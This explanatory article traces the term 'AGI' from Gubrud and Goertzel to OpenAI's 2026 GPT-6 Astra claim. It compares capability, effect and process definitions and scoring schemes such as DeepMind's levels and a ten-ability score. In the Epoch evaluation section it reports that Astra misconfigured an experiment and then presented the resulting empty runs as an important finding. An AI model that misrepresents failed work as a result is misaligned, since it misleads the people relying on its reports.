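# Names for human-level AI: the term "AGI", its capability-based replacements and its reputation

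## What "AGI" means and where the term came from

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence that can do most or all of the mental tasks people can do. The phrase first appeared in 1997, and a small group of researchers spread it during the 2000s. Today leading AI companies name AGI as their goal, and investors, forecasters and legislators argue about how close it is. In September 2026 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, said that AGI might have arrived or be imminent with its new model, Astra. Musser (2026) observed in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that machines had reached AGI several years earlier by some older definitions but still lacked essential abilities by others.

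Because the same machine can be called AGI or not, the term is of little use for writing a rule or scoring a forecast. Some researchers have therefore tried to make AGI measurable. Others prefer to name a particular ability, such as automating scientific research, or a particular result, such as a jump in economic growth. Reputation is a separate reason for changing the word. AGI was first used by a fringe and later by executives with products to sell, and some people avoid or adopt the term because of who else uses it.

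### Narrow AI, general AI and neighbouring terms

Narrow AI does one task or a clearly bounded set of them. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, could only play chess. General AI handles a wide range of tasks, including ones its makers did not prepare it for. The large language models behind chatbots are the most familiar example of breadth. Developers train them to predict the next word in a text, and the same model can then draft a letter, summarise a contract or write a computer program.

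The range of tasks a system can handle is separate from how well it does them. Musser contrasts the pocket calculator, which is superhuman but narrow, with the first large language models, which were general but barely articulate. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) made the same distinction in the Google DeepMind paper *Position: Levels of AGI* when they sorted the systems of the time. They put AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, among the narrow systems that outperform every human, and the 2023 version of ChatGPT among the general systems that did most tasks about as well as an unskilled person, or a little better.

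In 1980 the philosopher John Searle gave the name "strong AI" to the view that "the appropriately programmed computer really is a mind" and literally understands things. Some writers have also used the term as a synonym for general AI. Searle rejected the view he had named. In his best-known example, a person who reads no Chinese sits in a room and answers Chinese messages by following written rules for handling the characters. The answers could be perfect, but the person would understand none of the conversation. Strong AI in Searle's sense is therefore independent of performance, because two machines could give identical answers to every question even if only one of them had a mind.

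"Human-level AI" describes a system's performance. A program that could take over any desk job, with no more instruction than a new employee gets, would qualify. Ben Goertzel, the researcher who did most to spread the term "AGI", has long disliked this alternative. He said so when he noted that mainstream AI conferences had begun to hold workshops on "human level intelligence" (Goertzel, 2007). Nearly two decades later, he told Musser that the human level is "an arbitrary point".

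Superintelligence lies well above that point. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), a paper on AI and national security, uses the word for systems "vastly more capable than humans at virtually all tasks". That would include a hypothetical system that outdid the best mathematicians, the best diplomats and the best people in nearly every other field, but not AlphaFold, which is superhuman at a single task. The word has recently acquired a second, official meaning in the United States, where federal documents can now use it even for a spam filter. An executive order of 29 September 2026 directed federal agencies to write "super intelligence" where they had written "artificial intelligence", as Tewari (2026) recounts in *Why Rebranding AI as “Superintelligence” is Dumb*.

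### Origin of the term

The computer scientist John McCarthy introduced the term "artificial intelligence" in a 1955 proposal for a workshop at Dartmouth College. According to Tewari, McCarthy wanted to separate his interest in reasoning and logical deduction from cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines that Norbert Wiener had established. Many of the field's founders hoped to build machines that matched human intelligence, but by the 1990s most AI research concerned systems for narrow tasks, and the people who still talked of building thinking machines had a poor reputation.

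The phrase "artificial general intelligence" first appeared in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a paper Mark Gubrud of the University of Maryland wrote for a November 1997 conference on molecular nanotechnology, the proposed manufacture of objects molecule by molecule. Gubrud argued that weapons factories able to run and copy themselves would make an armed peace between equal powers unstable, because a country that began its build-up slightly late could fall far behind. Self-replicating machinery was one route to such factories, and advanced AI was another. In his view, AI could remove the limit that people had always placed on how fast countries could arm, because people tire, make mistakes and resist being sent into senseless wars.

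Gubrud defined advanced artificial general intelligence as "AI systems that rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed". They could also acquire general knowledge, reason with it, and be used in almost any part of industry or war where people would otherwise have to do the thinking. He wrote that such systems need not copy the brain or be conscious, as long as they could replace human brains in tasks such as running a mine, piloting an aircraft or planning a battle. He thought that a machine that merely reproduced human intelligence would probably surpass people, since it would not tire and its owners could copy it instead of educating each new one for twenty years.

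Gubrud's phrase did not catch on, and the people who later popularized it had not seen his use of it. Around 2002, Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book of papers by researchers who aimed to build machines with human-level or greater abilities. Goertzel (2011), in *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, recalled that the working title was "Real AI" and that he thought it too controversial. He told the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in an interview that this was because narrow AI is also real AI. He emailed friends for suggestions, and Shane Legg, a former employee who later co-founded DeepMind, proposed "Artificial General Intelligence".

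The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil was then using "strong AI" for roughly the same thing, with "narrow AI" as its opposite. Goertzel and Pennachin objected to "strong AI" because Searle had already given the phrase a different meaning, and because its natural opposite, "weak AI", seemed needlessly insulting to the builders of existing systems. Goertzel pointed out that Deep Blue was a rather strong chess player. In a later interview, AI Podcast's *Origin of the term AGI (Ben Goertzel)*, he said that his correspondents also discussed "broad AI" and "wide AI". The researcher Pei Wang wanted "general artificial intelligence", but the others turned it down because Americans would have read the initials as "gay". Legg's version also appealed because it echoed the "g factor", or general intelligence, that psychologists try to measure with IQ tests.

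Accounts of the naming differ a little. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper that Legg co-wrote, dates his suggestion to 2001. In the podcast interview, Goertzel was unsure whether the idea came from Legg or from Peter Voss, another researcher in the group. Voss told an interviewer for the chip company Intel that he, Goertzel and Legg had decided on the term together. Legg has the best claim to the suggestion, because Goertzel named him in the 2011 post and in the MIRI interview. Voss's account is compatible with that, since the three could have agreed on a term that Legg had suggested.

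In *Artificial general intelligence*, the editors Goertzel and Pennachin (2007) used the new name to distinguish a body of research, which they thought had no name yet, from narrow AI and from the mainstream of their own field. They wrote that AGI work differed from "run-of-the-mill" research in being "explicitly focused on engineering general intelligence in the short term". Burnell and colleagues quote the book's description of AGI systems, which would have a reasonable degree of self-understanding and self-control, solve varied problems in varied settings, and learn to solve problems unknown to them when their makers built them. The description doesn't compare these systems with people, so a machine could satisfy it and still be much worse than a person at most jobs. The term therefore did not originally refer to a single agreed threshold.

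Goertzel never fully liked the term and objected to each of its words. "Artificial" suggests a tool. "Intelligence" has no settled meaning, and Legg and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter once collected more than seventy definitions of it. "General" cannot be literally true of any machine people could build. Hutter had given a mathematical description of an agent, AIXI, that would be truly general across all computable environments, but it would need infinite computing power. Every real system is better at some problems than at others, so generality is a matter of degree.

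### Process, capability and effect

Definitions of advanced AI also differ in what evidence would show whether a machine meets them. Process-based definitions concern what goes on inside the machine, such as whether it understands or is conscious. Capability-based definitions concern what it can do, whatever its inner workings. Effect-based definitions concern what happens in the world once people use it.

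Suppose a program can do everything an accountant does, but the law forbids firms to use it. Under a capability-based definition of an "artificial accountant", the program qualifies once it passes suitable tests. If the definition requires machines to do half of all accounting work, the program doesn't qualify, because the ban leaves that work to human accountants. If the definition requires real understanding of the accounts, passing the tests doesn't settle whether the program qualifies.

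Morris and colleagues argue for defining AGI by capability. Scientists have no agreed method for determining whether a machine is conscious, so a definition that requires consciousness, like Searle's strong AI, is impractical. Capabilities are easier to measure and, in their view, matter more for judging a machine's impact. They acknowledge that mechanistic interpretability, the study of the computations inside AI models, may one day make it practical to measure a machine's internal processes.

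Gubrud's definition mixes process and capability, but it is best read as capability-based. Morris and colleagues class it as an analogy with the brain because it requires a machine to rival the brain "in complexity", which is a requirement on the machine's internal workings. The rest of the definition concerns capability, and Gubrud's own commentary also emphasizes capability. A system that could run a factory and plan a battle with a thousandth of the brain's complexity would fail his opening clause but do everything he said mattered, so the comparison to the brain adds little to the definition.

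OpenAI's charter, a statement of principles from April 2018, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable ...". This is also a capability-based definition, since it sets no condition on how the systems function. It adds autonomy as a requirement and uses economic value to decide which tasks count. Morris and colleagues see economic value as a possible measure, but they identify two weaknesses in the definition. Some abilities that people associate with intelligence, such as artistic creativity, may have no well-defined price. The wording can also suggest that a system must be at work in the economy before it counts, which would bring the definition closer to one based on effects. A system that could outperform accountants but is forbidden to do their work would count as progress towards AGI only if "outperform" means "could outperform" rather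 than "does outperform".

AGI has also been defined purely by its effects. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, cites a December 2024 TechCrunch report that Microsoft and OpenAI have a financial definition of the term. Earnings depend on prices, competitors and the law as well as on what a system can do, so a narrow but very profitable product could in principle pass a financial threshold that a more capable system, given away free, would miss. "Transformative AI", meaning AI that changes society about as much as the industrial revolution did, is also defined by its effects, and its users do not present it as a measure of intelligence.

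### How crowded the vocabulary is

The term "AGI" has many alternatives. In *Concepts in advanced AI governance* (2023), the legal scholar Matthijs Maas reviewed the literature on governing advanced AI and found 101 definitions for 69 terms. He sorted them into four categories.

| Category | What the definition fixes | Some of the terms |
|---|---|---|
| Essence | The form of the system | Strong AI, human-level AI, AGI, superintelligence, foundation model |
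| Development | The route by which people build it | Whole-brain emulation (a digital copy of a brain), brain-like AGI, AGI from evolution |
| Sociotechnical change | Its impact on society | Transformative AI, general-purpose technology |
| Risk | A critical capability, often a dangerous one | Autonomous AI research, artificial capable intelligence, high-level machine intelligence |

These categories do not match the distinction between process, capability and effect. The essence group contains both claims about "actual minds" and claims about broad ability. The risk group mostly defines systems by specific capabilities, and the development group adds another basis for definition, how a system is built. Maas does not look for one correct term. An engineer trying to build a system, a social scientist studying its consequences and a regulator trying to control it may each need a different one.

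If regulators choose a term poorly, their rules can become outdated or leave loopholes. In the 1990s, Maas recounts, export controls applied to any "high-performance computer" above 195 million theoretical operations per second, and computers improved so fast that officials had to update the threshold six times within a decade. The Outer Space Treaty prohibited countries from placing weapons of mass destruction "in orbit", but the Soviet Union then developed a system that could carry nuclear weapons through space without, strictly speaking, putting them in orbit.

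Maas expects similar trouble for laws that rely on the term AGI, because an ambiguous term can cover too many systems or too few. He considers the risk-based approach perhaps the most promising for regulation, though many of its terms also need sharper definitions. He thinks an ambiguous word can still be useful, since governments have energy and environmental policies although nobody has settled the exact boundaries of "energy" or "the environment". He also sees a democratic use for the term AGI, because several leading laboratories say they are trying to build it and the public can question that goal more easily by using the laboratories' own name for it.

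AGI appears in two of Maas's categories, under essence for its breadth of ability and under sociotechnical change in a version that concerns economic competitiveness. In *Unsocial Intelligence*, Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart find that definitions of AGI rest on incompatible values and assumptions, so the differences between them go beyond loose wording. If so, people could agree on how to measure each version and still disagree about which one should be called AGI.

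## Why people who say "AGI" describe different systems

A system can meet one sensible definition of AGI and fail another that sounds nearly the same, because how many kinds of task a system can do and how well it does them vary independently. People also differ in ability, so "human level" isn't a fixed amount, and AI systems are far better at some tasks than at others. These differences make it misleading to talk of "reaching AGI" as if it were a single threshold.

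### The case against a single threshold

A machine can do many kinds of tasks without doing them well, or do only a few well, so a definition of AGI has to set a minimum for both breadth and level of ability. People who use the term often state only one. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, uses "AGI" for breadth alone. He told Musser that many people who say "AGI" now mean what he would call artificial superintelligence.

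*The Relativity of AGI* (Majumdar, 2026) points out that no program could do every task, because some problems have no general solution by computation. The best-known example is the halting problem, which asks for a program that can work out whether any given program will eventually stop. A definition of AGI must therefore limit the tasks it requires, and the choice of tasks largely determines which machines qualify.

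Majumdar puts this in mathematical form. A system $A$ gets a score $\Pi(\tau, A; B)$ on a task $\tau$ when it has a budget $B$ of computing power, time and other resources. Its generality is its average score over tasks drawn from a distribution $\mu$, which states how often each task comes up:

$$\mathcal{G}_\mu(A;B) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\mu}[\Pi(\tau,A;B)]$$

The formula gives no number until someone chooses $\mu$. Suppose a system scores 98% on research-level mathematics and 41% on professional tasks, as Astra does on two benchmarks in OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*. If nine tasks in ten are mathematics and the rest are professional, its average is about 92%. If the proportions are reversed, its average is about 47%. With a threshold of 80%, the system would count as AGI under the first mix but not the second.

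The word "human" leaves a similar choice open. OpenAI has also described AGI as AI that is "generally smarter than humans". Rebecca Johnson of the University of Sydney, who studies AI evaluation, responded in Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026) with the questions "Which humans? Smarter at what?" People who compare AI with humans answer them differently:

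- **Ordinary people.** In ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, which reports results on a set of unfamiliar puzzle games, the comparison group is about 500 members of the public. The human baseline is the median number of moves among those who finished each level.
- **Experts.** Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, defines AGI as "an AI as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks" that people can do with a computer.
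- **Humanity as a whole.** Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales told Information Age that he would be amazed if Astra had matched "all human cognitive capabilities". No individual would meet that standard, since nobody is a leading surgeon, composer and physicist at once.

These differences matter more because AI progress has been uneven, or "jagged". Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, notes that if progress had been smooth, like a child's from preschool to a doctorate, AI might have met all the definitions at roughly the same time.

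By November 2026 an OpenAI system had proved part of the Yang–Mills problem, a famous question in mathematical physics. *OpenAI's Yang-Mills proof makes checking the scarce work* (Linford, 2026) reported that physicists appointed by the company had affirmed the computer-checked version. Astra helped prove that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers are at most 186 apart. The best known bound had been 246 for more than a decade, until the mathematician Julia Stadlmann recently lowered it to 240.

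The same generation of models still falls short at ordinary professional work. In October 2026 the research group Epoch AI gave six models 11 realistic tasks from its own work, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Epoch graded the results by the standards it applies to its employees. The two highest-scoring models, Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, met 65% of the requirements on average (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). Epoch would have rejected or revised all of these results if an employee had submitted them.

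Some of the mistakes showed poor judgement. When Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models, it allowed them too little text to finish their answers, and 22% of the runs returned nothing. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models. The systems generally did better on clearly defined tasks, such as coding, than on open-ended ones. Epoch had also dropped one easy task, making a basic chart, because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable one on the first try.

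*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported another round in November with newer versions of both models. Again, none of the six systems met the employee standard on any task. Most adults would also fail Epoch's tasks, so the results don't place these systems below the average person. But they show that a system can help settle a question specialists had worked on for years and still be unable to replace a competent research assistant.

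### GPT-6 Astra and the "AGI era"

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, a model that can operate a computer much as a person does, moving between websites, spreadsheets and other programs. Fried (2026) reported for Axios that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, personally believed the company had reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra qualified (*"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*). "I think it might be about this model," he told reporters, and he ended the briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era."

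Other remarks from the briefing were less definite. *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet* (Forlini, 2026) reports Brockman saying that AGI had come in bits and pieces rather than in the one big moment he had once predicted, and that it was reasonable to call Astra the first AGI. *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026) quotes a report in The New Stack that Brockman called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing". When someone asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, Brockman replied that the term no longer triggered anything in the company's contract with Microsoft and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept".

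Shortly before the launch, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had dismissed AGI on a podcast as "a very poorly defined" and "irrelevant marketing term". Siegler thought Brockman was now using the term for marketing. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote after the release that "AGI has arrived".

Brockman's reported remarks give no definition of AGI to check his claim against, so journalists supplied one. *'Welcome to the AGI era'* (Franzen, 2026) compares his claim with the definition in OpenAI's charter, which requires AGI to outperform people at *most* economically valuable work. Forlini paraphrased OpenAI's definition as a system that can do *all* such work at least as well as people. A machine that could not cut hair would fail Forlini's version but could still meet the charter's.

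### Astra under four definitions

In a 2023 essay, Agüera y Arcas and the computer scientist Peter Norvig argued that AGI had already arrived, because large language models could do things nobody had directly trained them to do. Agüera y Arcas reasons that predicting the next word takes considerable knowledge of the world as well as grammar, so a system that masters language can attempt an open-ended range of tasks. Musser points out that human abilities are more separate, since people who lose language through brain damage may still play chess or compose music. Agüera y Arcas answers that language models have no clear division between language and reasoning.

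Astra is clearly AGI by this definition, but so were the chatbots of 2023, which weakens the suggestion that Astra was the first AGI. The definition sets no minimum level of skill, so a system could qualify and still do most things badly.

**Gubrud's definition.** Nobody has a good way to compare Astra's complexity with the brain's, but Astra works quickly and can reason with general knowledge. Gubrud's remaining condition is that the system be able to take over the thinking almost anywhere in industry or war. OpenAI's examples for Astra include laying out a circuit board, formatting a legal contract and drafting a tax return. If use under close human supervision counts, Astra comes close to meeting this condition. But Gubrud had in mind machines that replace human brains in such work, and Astra fails on that stricter reading because Epoch's staff would have had to correct everything the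 models gave them.

Astra probably does not meet the definition of AGI in OpenAI's charter, which requires a system to outperform people at most economically valuable work. OpenAI has not shown that Astra does this, and it reported no result for Astra on GDPval, its own test of such work (EconoTimes, 2026). Epoch's tests, which do apply a human standard, count against Astra. Many jobs also involve handling objects or dealing with people in person, and the charter, unlike Mollick's definition, does not exclude such work.

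Whether a system counts as AGI also depends on when someone judges it, because the list of valuable tasks changes. The computer scientist Togelius (2025), in *Stop talking about AGI, it's lazy and misleading*, points out that copying manuscripts and setting type were once skilled occupations, but machines took over both and people found other work. He argues that civilisation has already reached AGI several times under a literal reading of the economic definition. Fixing the list at a given date would avoid this, but then the meaning of "AGI" would depend on the date chosen.

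**Continual learning.** A stricter definition requires a system to keep learning after its developers have finished training it, as an employee learns on the job. Musser lists the lack of this ability as a shortcoming of current models. Astra partly makes up for it in Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, where it can keep notes during a long project and search earlier parts of the work. It also learns quickly within a single task. In the more favourable of ARC Prize's two test set-ups, it needed fewer moves than the median person on 96% of the puzzle levels.

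None of this changes the underlying model, so Astra fails if learning has to alter the system itself. Someone who accepts its searchable written record as memory could argue that it passes. ARC Prize, which defines AGI in terms of how efficiently a system acquires skills, called the results meaningful progress but did not claim that Astra was AGI.

### Why the disagreement became a problem

Toner argues that differences between definitions did little harm when every version of AGI was far away. She compares the concept to a fuzzy cloud of related points. In the early 2000s, when AI systems were narrow, listeners understood that someone who spoke of AGI meant much more capable and general machines, even if they pictured different points in the cloud.

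Today's systems meet some people's definitions of AGI and fall well short of others'. One person may now use "AGI" for o3, an OpenAI model from 2025, when it has access to tools. Another may mean an AI that could run civilisation without people, and someone else a conscious machine that works exactly like a human brain. Toner thinks the term stopped being useful as early as November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT. The chatbot was below human level in most ways but was general in a way that AI had not been before large language models.

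She notes that serious people announced the arrival of AGI in April 2025, December 2025 and February 2026, while others still thought it was at least a decade away. Different forecasts of progress cannot fully explain this, because both sides can examine the systems that are said to be AGI already. They might still disagree about how well those systems work, but in Astra's case the four definitions lead to different answers from the same evidence.

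### AGI as an essentially contested concept

More evidence may not settle the disagreement over what counts as AGI. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) applies an idea from the philosopher W. B. Gallie, who called some concepts in politics, art and morality "essentially contested". People keep disagreeing about when such concepts apply, even though no one is confused. For example, two people can agree on every fact about how a country is governed and still dispute whether it is a democracy, because "democracy" both describes a system of government and expresses approval of it.

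Aguilera Briones finds several of Gallie's conditions in "general intelligence". Calling a system generally intelligent credits it with an achievement, the term covers many abilities that people can weigh differently, and people revise it as new cases arise. Rival users also know that others dispute their usage. It is less clear whether AGI meets all of the conditions. One is that the rivals recognise a shared exemplar, or model case, and Aguilera Briones leaves open whether they do. The human mind is an obvious candidate, although people disagree about which of its features a machine would have to match.

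Aguilera Briones illustrated how much the definition matters by applying several to the claim that current AI systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult at many cognitive tasks. On evidence from 2024 and 2025, the claim held only under a definition based on task performance. It did not hold under definitions based on levels of capability, psychological testing or efficiency of learning. An economic definition could not be applied without data on how far AI had replaced workers, and under another approach, whether a system is AGI is not a yes-or-no question. Aguilera Briones was the only person to choose and score the definitions, so this is an illustration rather than an independent test, but Astra gives a similarly mixed result.

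But "essentially" is probably too strong. People can argue about democracy indefinitely because they want conflicting things from it, such as majority rule and firm protection for minorities. The capability-based definitions of AGI don't conflict, because a machine that did every task better than every person and kept learning would satisfy all of them. Only people who require consciousness or a brain-like design would still object. Better systems could therefore end much of the dispute. Until then, new test results will keep satisfying some definitions and not others.

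### When a vague word misleads

People who defend the term can reply that many useful words are vague. Toner herself mentions love, life, justice and freedom, and Maas made a similar point about "energy" and "the environment". Biologists can study viruses without deciding whether viruses are alive, because their experiments don't depend on the answer. When a decision depends on what a vague word means, people replace the word with a rule. Surgeons who remove organs for transplant rely on medical and legal criteria for death, not on a general idea of life. Judges who want to do justice still have to apply statutes and precedents.

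A vague word misleads when someone takes a statement that is true in one sense and draws a conclusion that needs another. For example, someone might argue that AGI has arrived and that AGI can do most office jobs, so AI can now do most office jobs. The first premise is true by Agüera y Arcas's definition, and the second is true if AGI means something close to what OpenAI's charter describes. People may accept the conclusion without noticing that the meaning has changed, although Epoch's results are evidence against it.

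Togelius says the term also misleads by suggesting that AGI is one thing that arrives on one date, after which different rules apply. He grants that this may be true, but says people who believe it should argue for it openly instead of letting the word imply it. He recommends replacing "AGI" with something more precise whenever an argument depends on it, and expects this will often narrow the argument.

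Toner makes an exception for "AGI-pilled", slang for people who expect AI to become extremely capable soon, because it describes an outlook and does not need an exact threshold. But vagueness causes problems in laws and forecasts, because regulators could not tell which systems a law on "AGI" covered, and forecasters could not agree on whether a prediction of "AGI" by 2030 had come true.

Writers can also keep the term and define it. Mollick did this in November 2026 when he judged Claude Fable 5.2 to be "almost" AGI, or "Jagged AGI", by his definition based on experts and computer work. A reader who disagrees can name a task on which the model falls short of most experts. From the phrase "Jagged AGI" alone, a reader cannot tell which people or tasks Mollick had in mind.

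## Making AGI measurable: levels, ability scores and speed of learning

Several groups of researchers have kept the term "AGI" and tried to make it measurable. Some compare a system's performance with that of people at different skill levels, some score it on a list of human mental abilities, and others measure how quickly it learns something new. These methods can give very different results for the same system, especially one that has extensive knowledge but keeps no memory from one day to the next.

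### Levels of performance

Morris and colleagues replaced the single threshold with a series of levels, much as engineers grade self-driving cars by how much of the driving the car does. They started from six principles, according to which a definition of AGI should:

- concern what a system can do, not how it works inside;
- cover both the range of tasks and how well the system does them;
- require mental tasks but not physical ones;
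- count what a system could do, whether or not anyone has put it to work;
- use tasks that people value in real life;
- describe stages on a path instead of one endpoint.

The mental tasks include "metacognitive" ones, which involve managing one's own thinking. Examples are learning a new skill and knowing when to ask a person for help.

| Level | Performance required | Narrow examples (2023) | General examples (2023) |
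|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | None | Calculator software | Online services that pass small jobs to human workers |
| 1: Emerging | Equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2 |
| 2: Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Watson | None |
| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, the image generator DALL-E 2 | None |
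| 4: Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None |
| 5: Superhuman | Better than every human | AlphaFold, the chess program Stockfish | None |

From level 2 upwards, the comparison group is adults who have the relevant skill. A translation program has to match the median translator, because the median adult may not know the language. A general system's level is the one it reaches on most mental tasks. In 2023 ChatGPT could write short essays and simple code at the Competent level but was still at the Emerging level for most other tasks, so Morris and colleagues classed it as "Emerging AGI".

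Several rival definitions of AGI fit different levels. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's claim that AGI had already arrived fits level 1, many older definitions fit level 2, and the definition in OpenAI's charter fits level 4.

The word "most" is imprecise. A system that reaches the 90th percentile on 60 tasks out of 100 and does very badly on the other 40 is an Expert AGI if "most" means more than half, but it isn't even Competent if "most" means nine tasks in ten. Morris and colleagues expect the right share to be very high, though below 100%, but they leave both the share and the list of tasks open, so nobody can say exactly where Astra belongs. It is far above the median skilled adult in mathematics, but Epoch's results make it doubtful that the same is true of most office work.

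### Grades of generality and autonomy

The scale has five levels of AI performance but only two of breadth, narrow and general. In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) call the scale a valuable starting point but argue that generality comes in degrees. Forecasters need to know how general a system is before they can estimate its impact. Regulators also need to know this, because a specialised system mostly causes problems within its own field, while a general one can cause them in many.

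Their own scale runs from G.0, a system that can do nothing, to G.5, a system that can do every human mental task. AlphaGo, which only plays the board game Go, is at G.1. A Waymo driverless car is at G.2, because driving combines a group of related tasks. The 2022 version of ChatGPT is at G.3 because it works across several domains, and a system at G.4 would master most domains. Morris and colleagues would put both AlphaGo and the car in the narrow column.

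The finer scale separates those two systems, but its upper grades have the same weakness as "most tasks". Whether a system has mastered a majority of domains depends on how the domains are divided. A system good at mathematics gets more credit if mathematics is one domain and all office work is another than if algebra and geometry are parts of a single "academic" domain.

Both papers treat autonomy separately from ability. Morris and colleagues grade autonomy by the AI's role: no AI, tool, consultant, collaborator, expert and agent, which works entirely on its own. More capable systems make the higher grades possible, but the people who deploy a system can choose a lower one. For example, a hospital could use an Expert AGI only as a consultant and leave every decision to its doctors. OpenAI's charter requires an AGI to be "highly autonomous", so a system used this way might not qualify as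 AGI under the charter.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel support the separation with their ratings. They rate the Waymo car as more autonomous than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic chatbot from 2024 that could operate a computer, although the chatbot is much more general. They also warn against making full autonomy a goal, because the people responsible for the system would lose control of it.

### The ten-ability score

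*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) is more specific about which humans AI must match and on which tasks. It defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". Its list of tasks comes from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human mental ability that underlies most modern intelligence tests. The theory has general intelligence at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning and memory below it, and dozens of narrow skills at the bottom.

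The definition uses ten broad abilities. Each counts for 10% of an "AGI score", and 100% means AGI. The published scores cover two OpenAI models:

| Ability (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
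| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

Working memory holds information during a task, such as a list of digits that someone has to reverse. Long-term memory storage means keeping new information from recent experience, such as the plot of a film or a user's correction. GPT-5 scored zero on it. Retrieval means recalling knowledge the system already has, which includes not making things up.

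In August 2026, the project website of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5, so Astra and its rivals had no official score there. Anyone can test a newer system by hand, because the definition specifies kinds of task instead of a fixed set of questions.

Hendrycks and colleagues don't present the score as a forecast of automation. A well-educated adult usually cannot do a surgeon's or an accountant's job, so a machine could score 100% and still lack the specialist knowledge that employers pay for. Hendrycks and colleagues use separate names for systems that do more, including "recursive AI", which carries out AI research by itself, and "replacement AI", which does almost all work better and more cheaply than people. Morris and colleagues' "Competent" level is harder to reach in this respect because it compares a system with people who have the relevant skill.

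### What the average assumes

Suppose a system has full marks on nine abilities and none on long-term memory storage. Its average is

$$\frac{9\times 100\% + 0\%}{10} = 90\%$$

If the weakest ability limits the overall score, the same system scores zero. Averaging makes sense if strength in one ability can make up for weakness in another, while limiting the score to the weakest ability makes sense if every ability is indispensable.

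Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, treats the two rules as parts of one family. For $n$ abilities with scores $s_1, \dots, s_n$, the generalised mean is

$$M_p = \left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i^{\,p}\right)^{1/p}$$

At $p=1$ this is the ordinary average. Low scores count for more as $p$ falls, and the result approaches the lowest score when $p$ becomes very negative. At $p=\tfrac{1}{2}$ the imaginary system scores 81%. As $p$ approaches 0 the formula becomes the geometric mean, which multiplies the $n$ scores and takes the $n$th root, so a single zero makes the result zero.

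Fourati's measure averages the results for all values of $p$ from −1 to 1. On this measure the imaginary system scores about 36%, GPT-5 scores 24% and GPT-4 scores 7%. The choice of rule also affects how much an improvement raises the overall score. If GPT-5's score for memory storage rose from 0% to 30%, its ordinary average would rise only from 57% to 60%, but its geometric mean would rise from zero to about 54%.

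Fourati prefers the stricter measure partly because GPT-5's score on it, 24%, is closer than the model's average to its results on ARC-AGI-2. Versions of GPT-5 scored between 10% and 18% on that set of abstract puzzles. This is weak evidence, because the two percentages measure different things and needn't match. By November 2026, ARC Prize listed OpenAI's newer GPT-6.2 at 95.8% on the same puzzles, but that score doesn't show whether GPT-6.2 can store long-term memories either.

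Neither averaging nor the weakest-ability rule is satisfactory. A blind person with full marks on everything except visual processing would also average 90% and score zero under the weakest-ability rule, yet nobody would say they lacked general intelligence. How much a missing ability matters depends on the use. A system with no long-term memory could answer a thousand separate legal questions well, but it could not run a year-long lawsuit unless someone or something else kept track of the case. Averaging is reasonable for the separate questions, but the weakest ability is a better guide for the lawsuit.

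Another option is to count how many tests a system passes. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and the policy researcher Miles Brundage proposed ten very different tasks and said that success on at least eight would be strong evidence of generality, according to AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI by NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (2026). If the same rule were applied to the ten abilities, both the blind person and the machine without memory would pass.

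### Human tests and machine minds

Psychologists identified the ten abilities by giving many tests to many people and looking for groups of tests on which the same people did well. They also found that people who are good at one kind of test tend to be good at the others, which is why a short test can reveal a lot about a person. Someone who can repeat a long list of digits backwards probably has a good working memory, which helps with arithmetic, reading and planning.

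A few lines of code can reverse a million digits and do nothing else, so a program's score on this test, unlike a person's, supports no conclusion about planning or reading. GPT-5's profile also departs from the human pattern, with full marks for mathematics and none for storing memories. Morris and colleagues want researchers to check each human test before using it on machines, because it may not measure the same ability or reveal much about how well they do real tasks.

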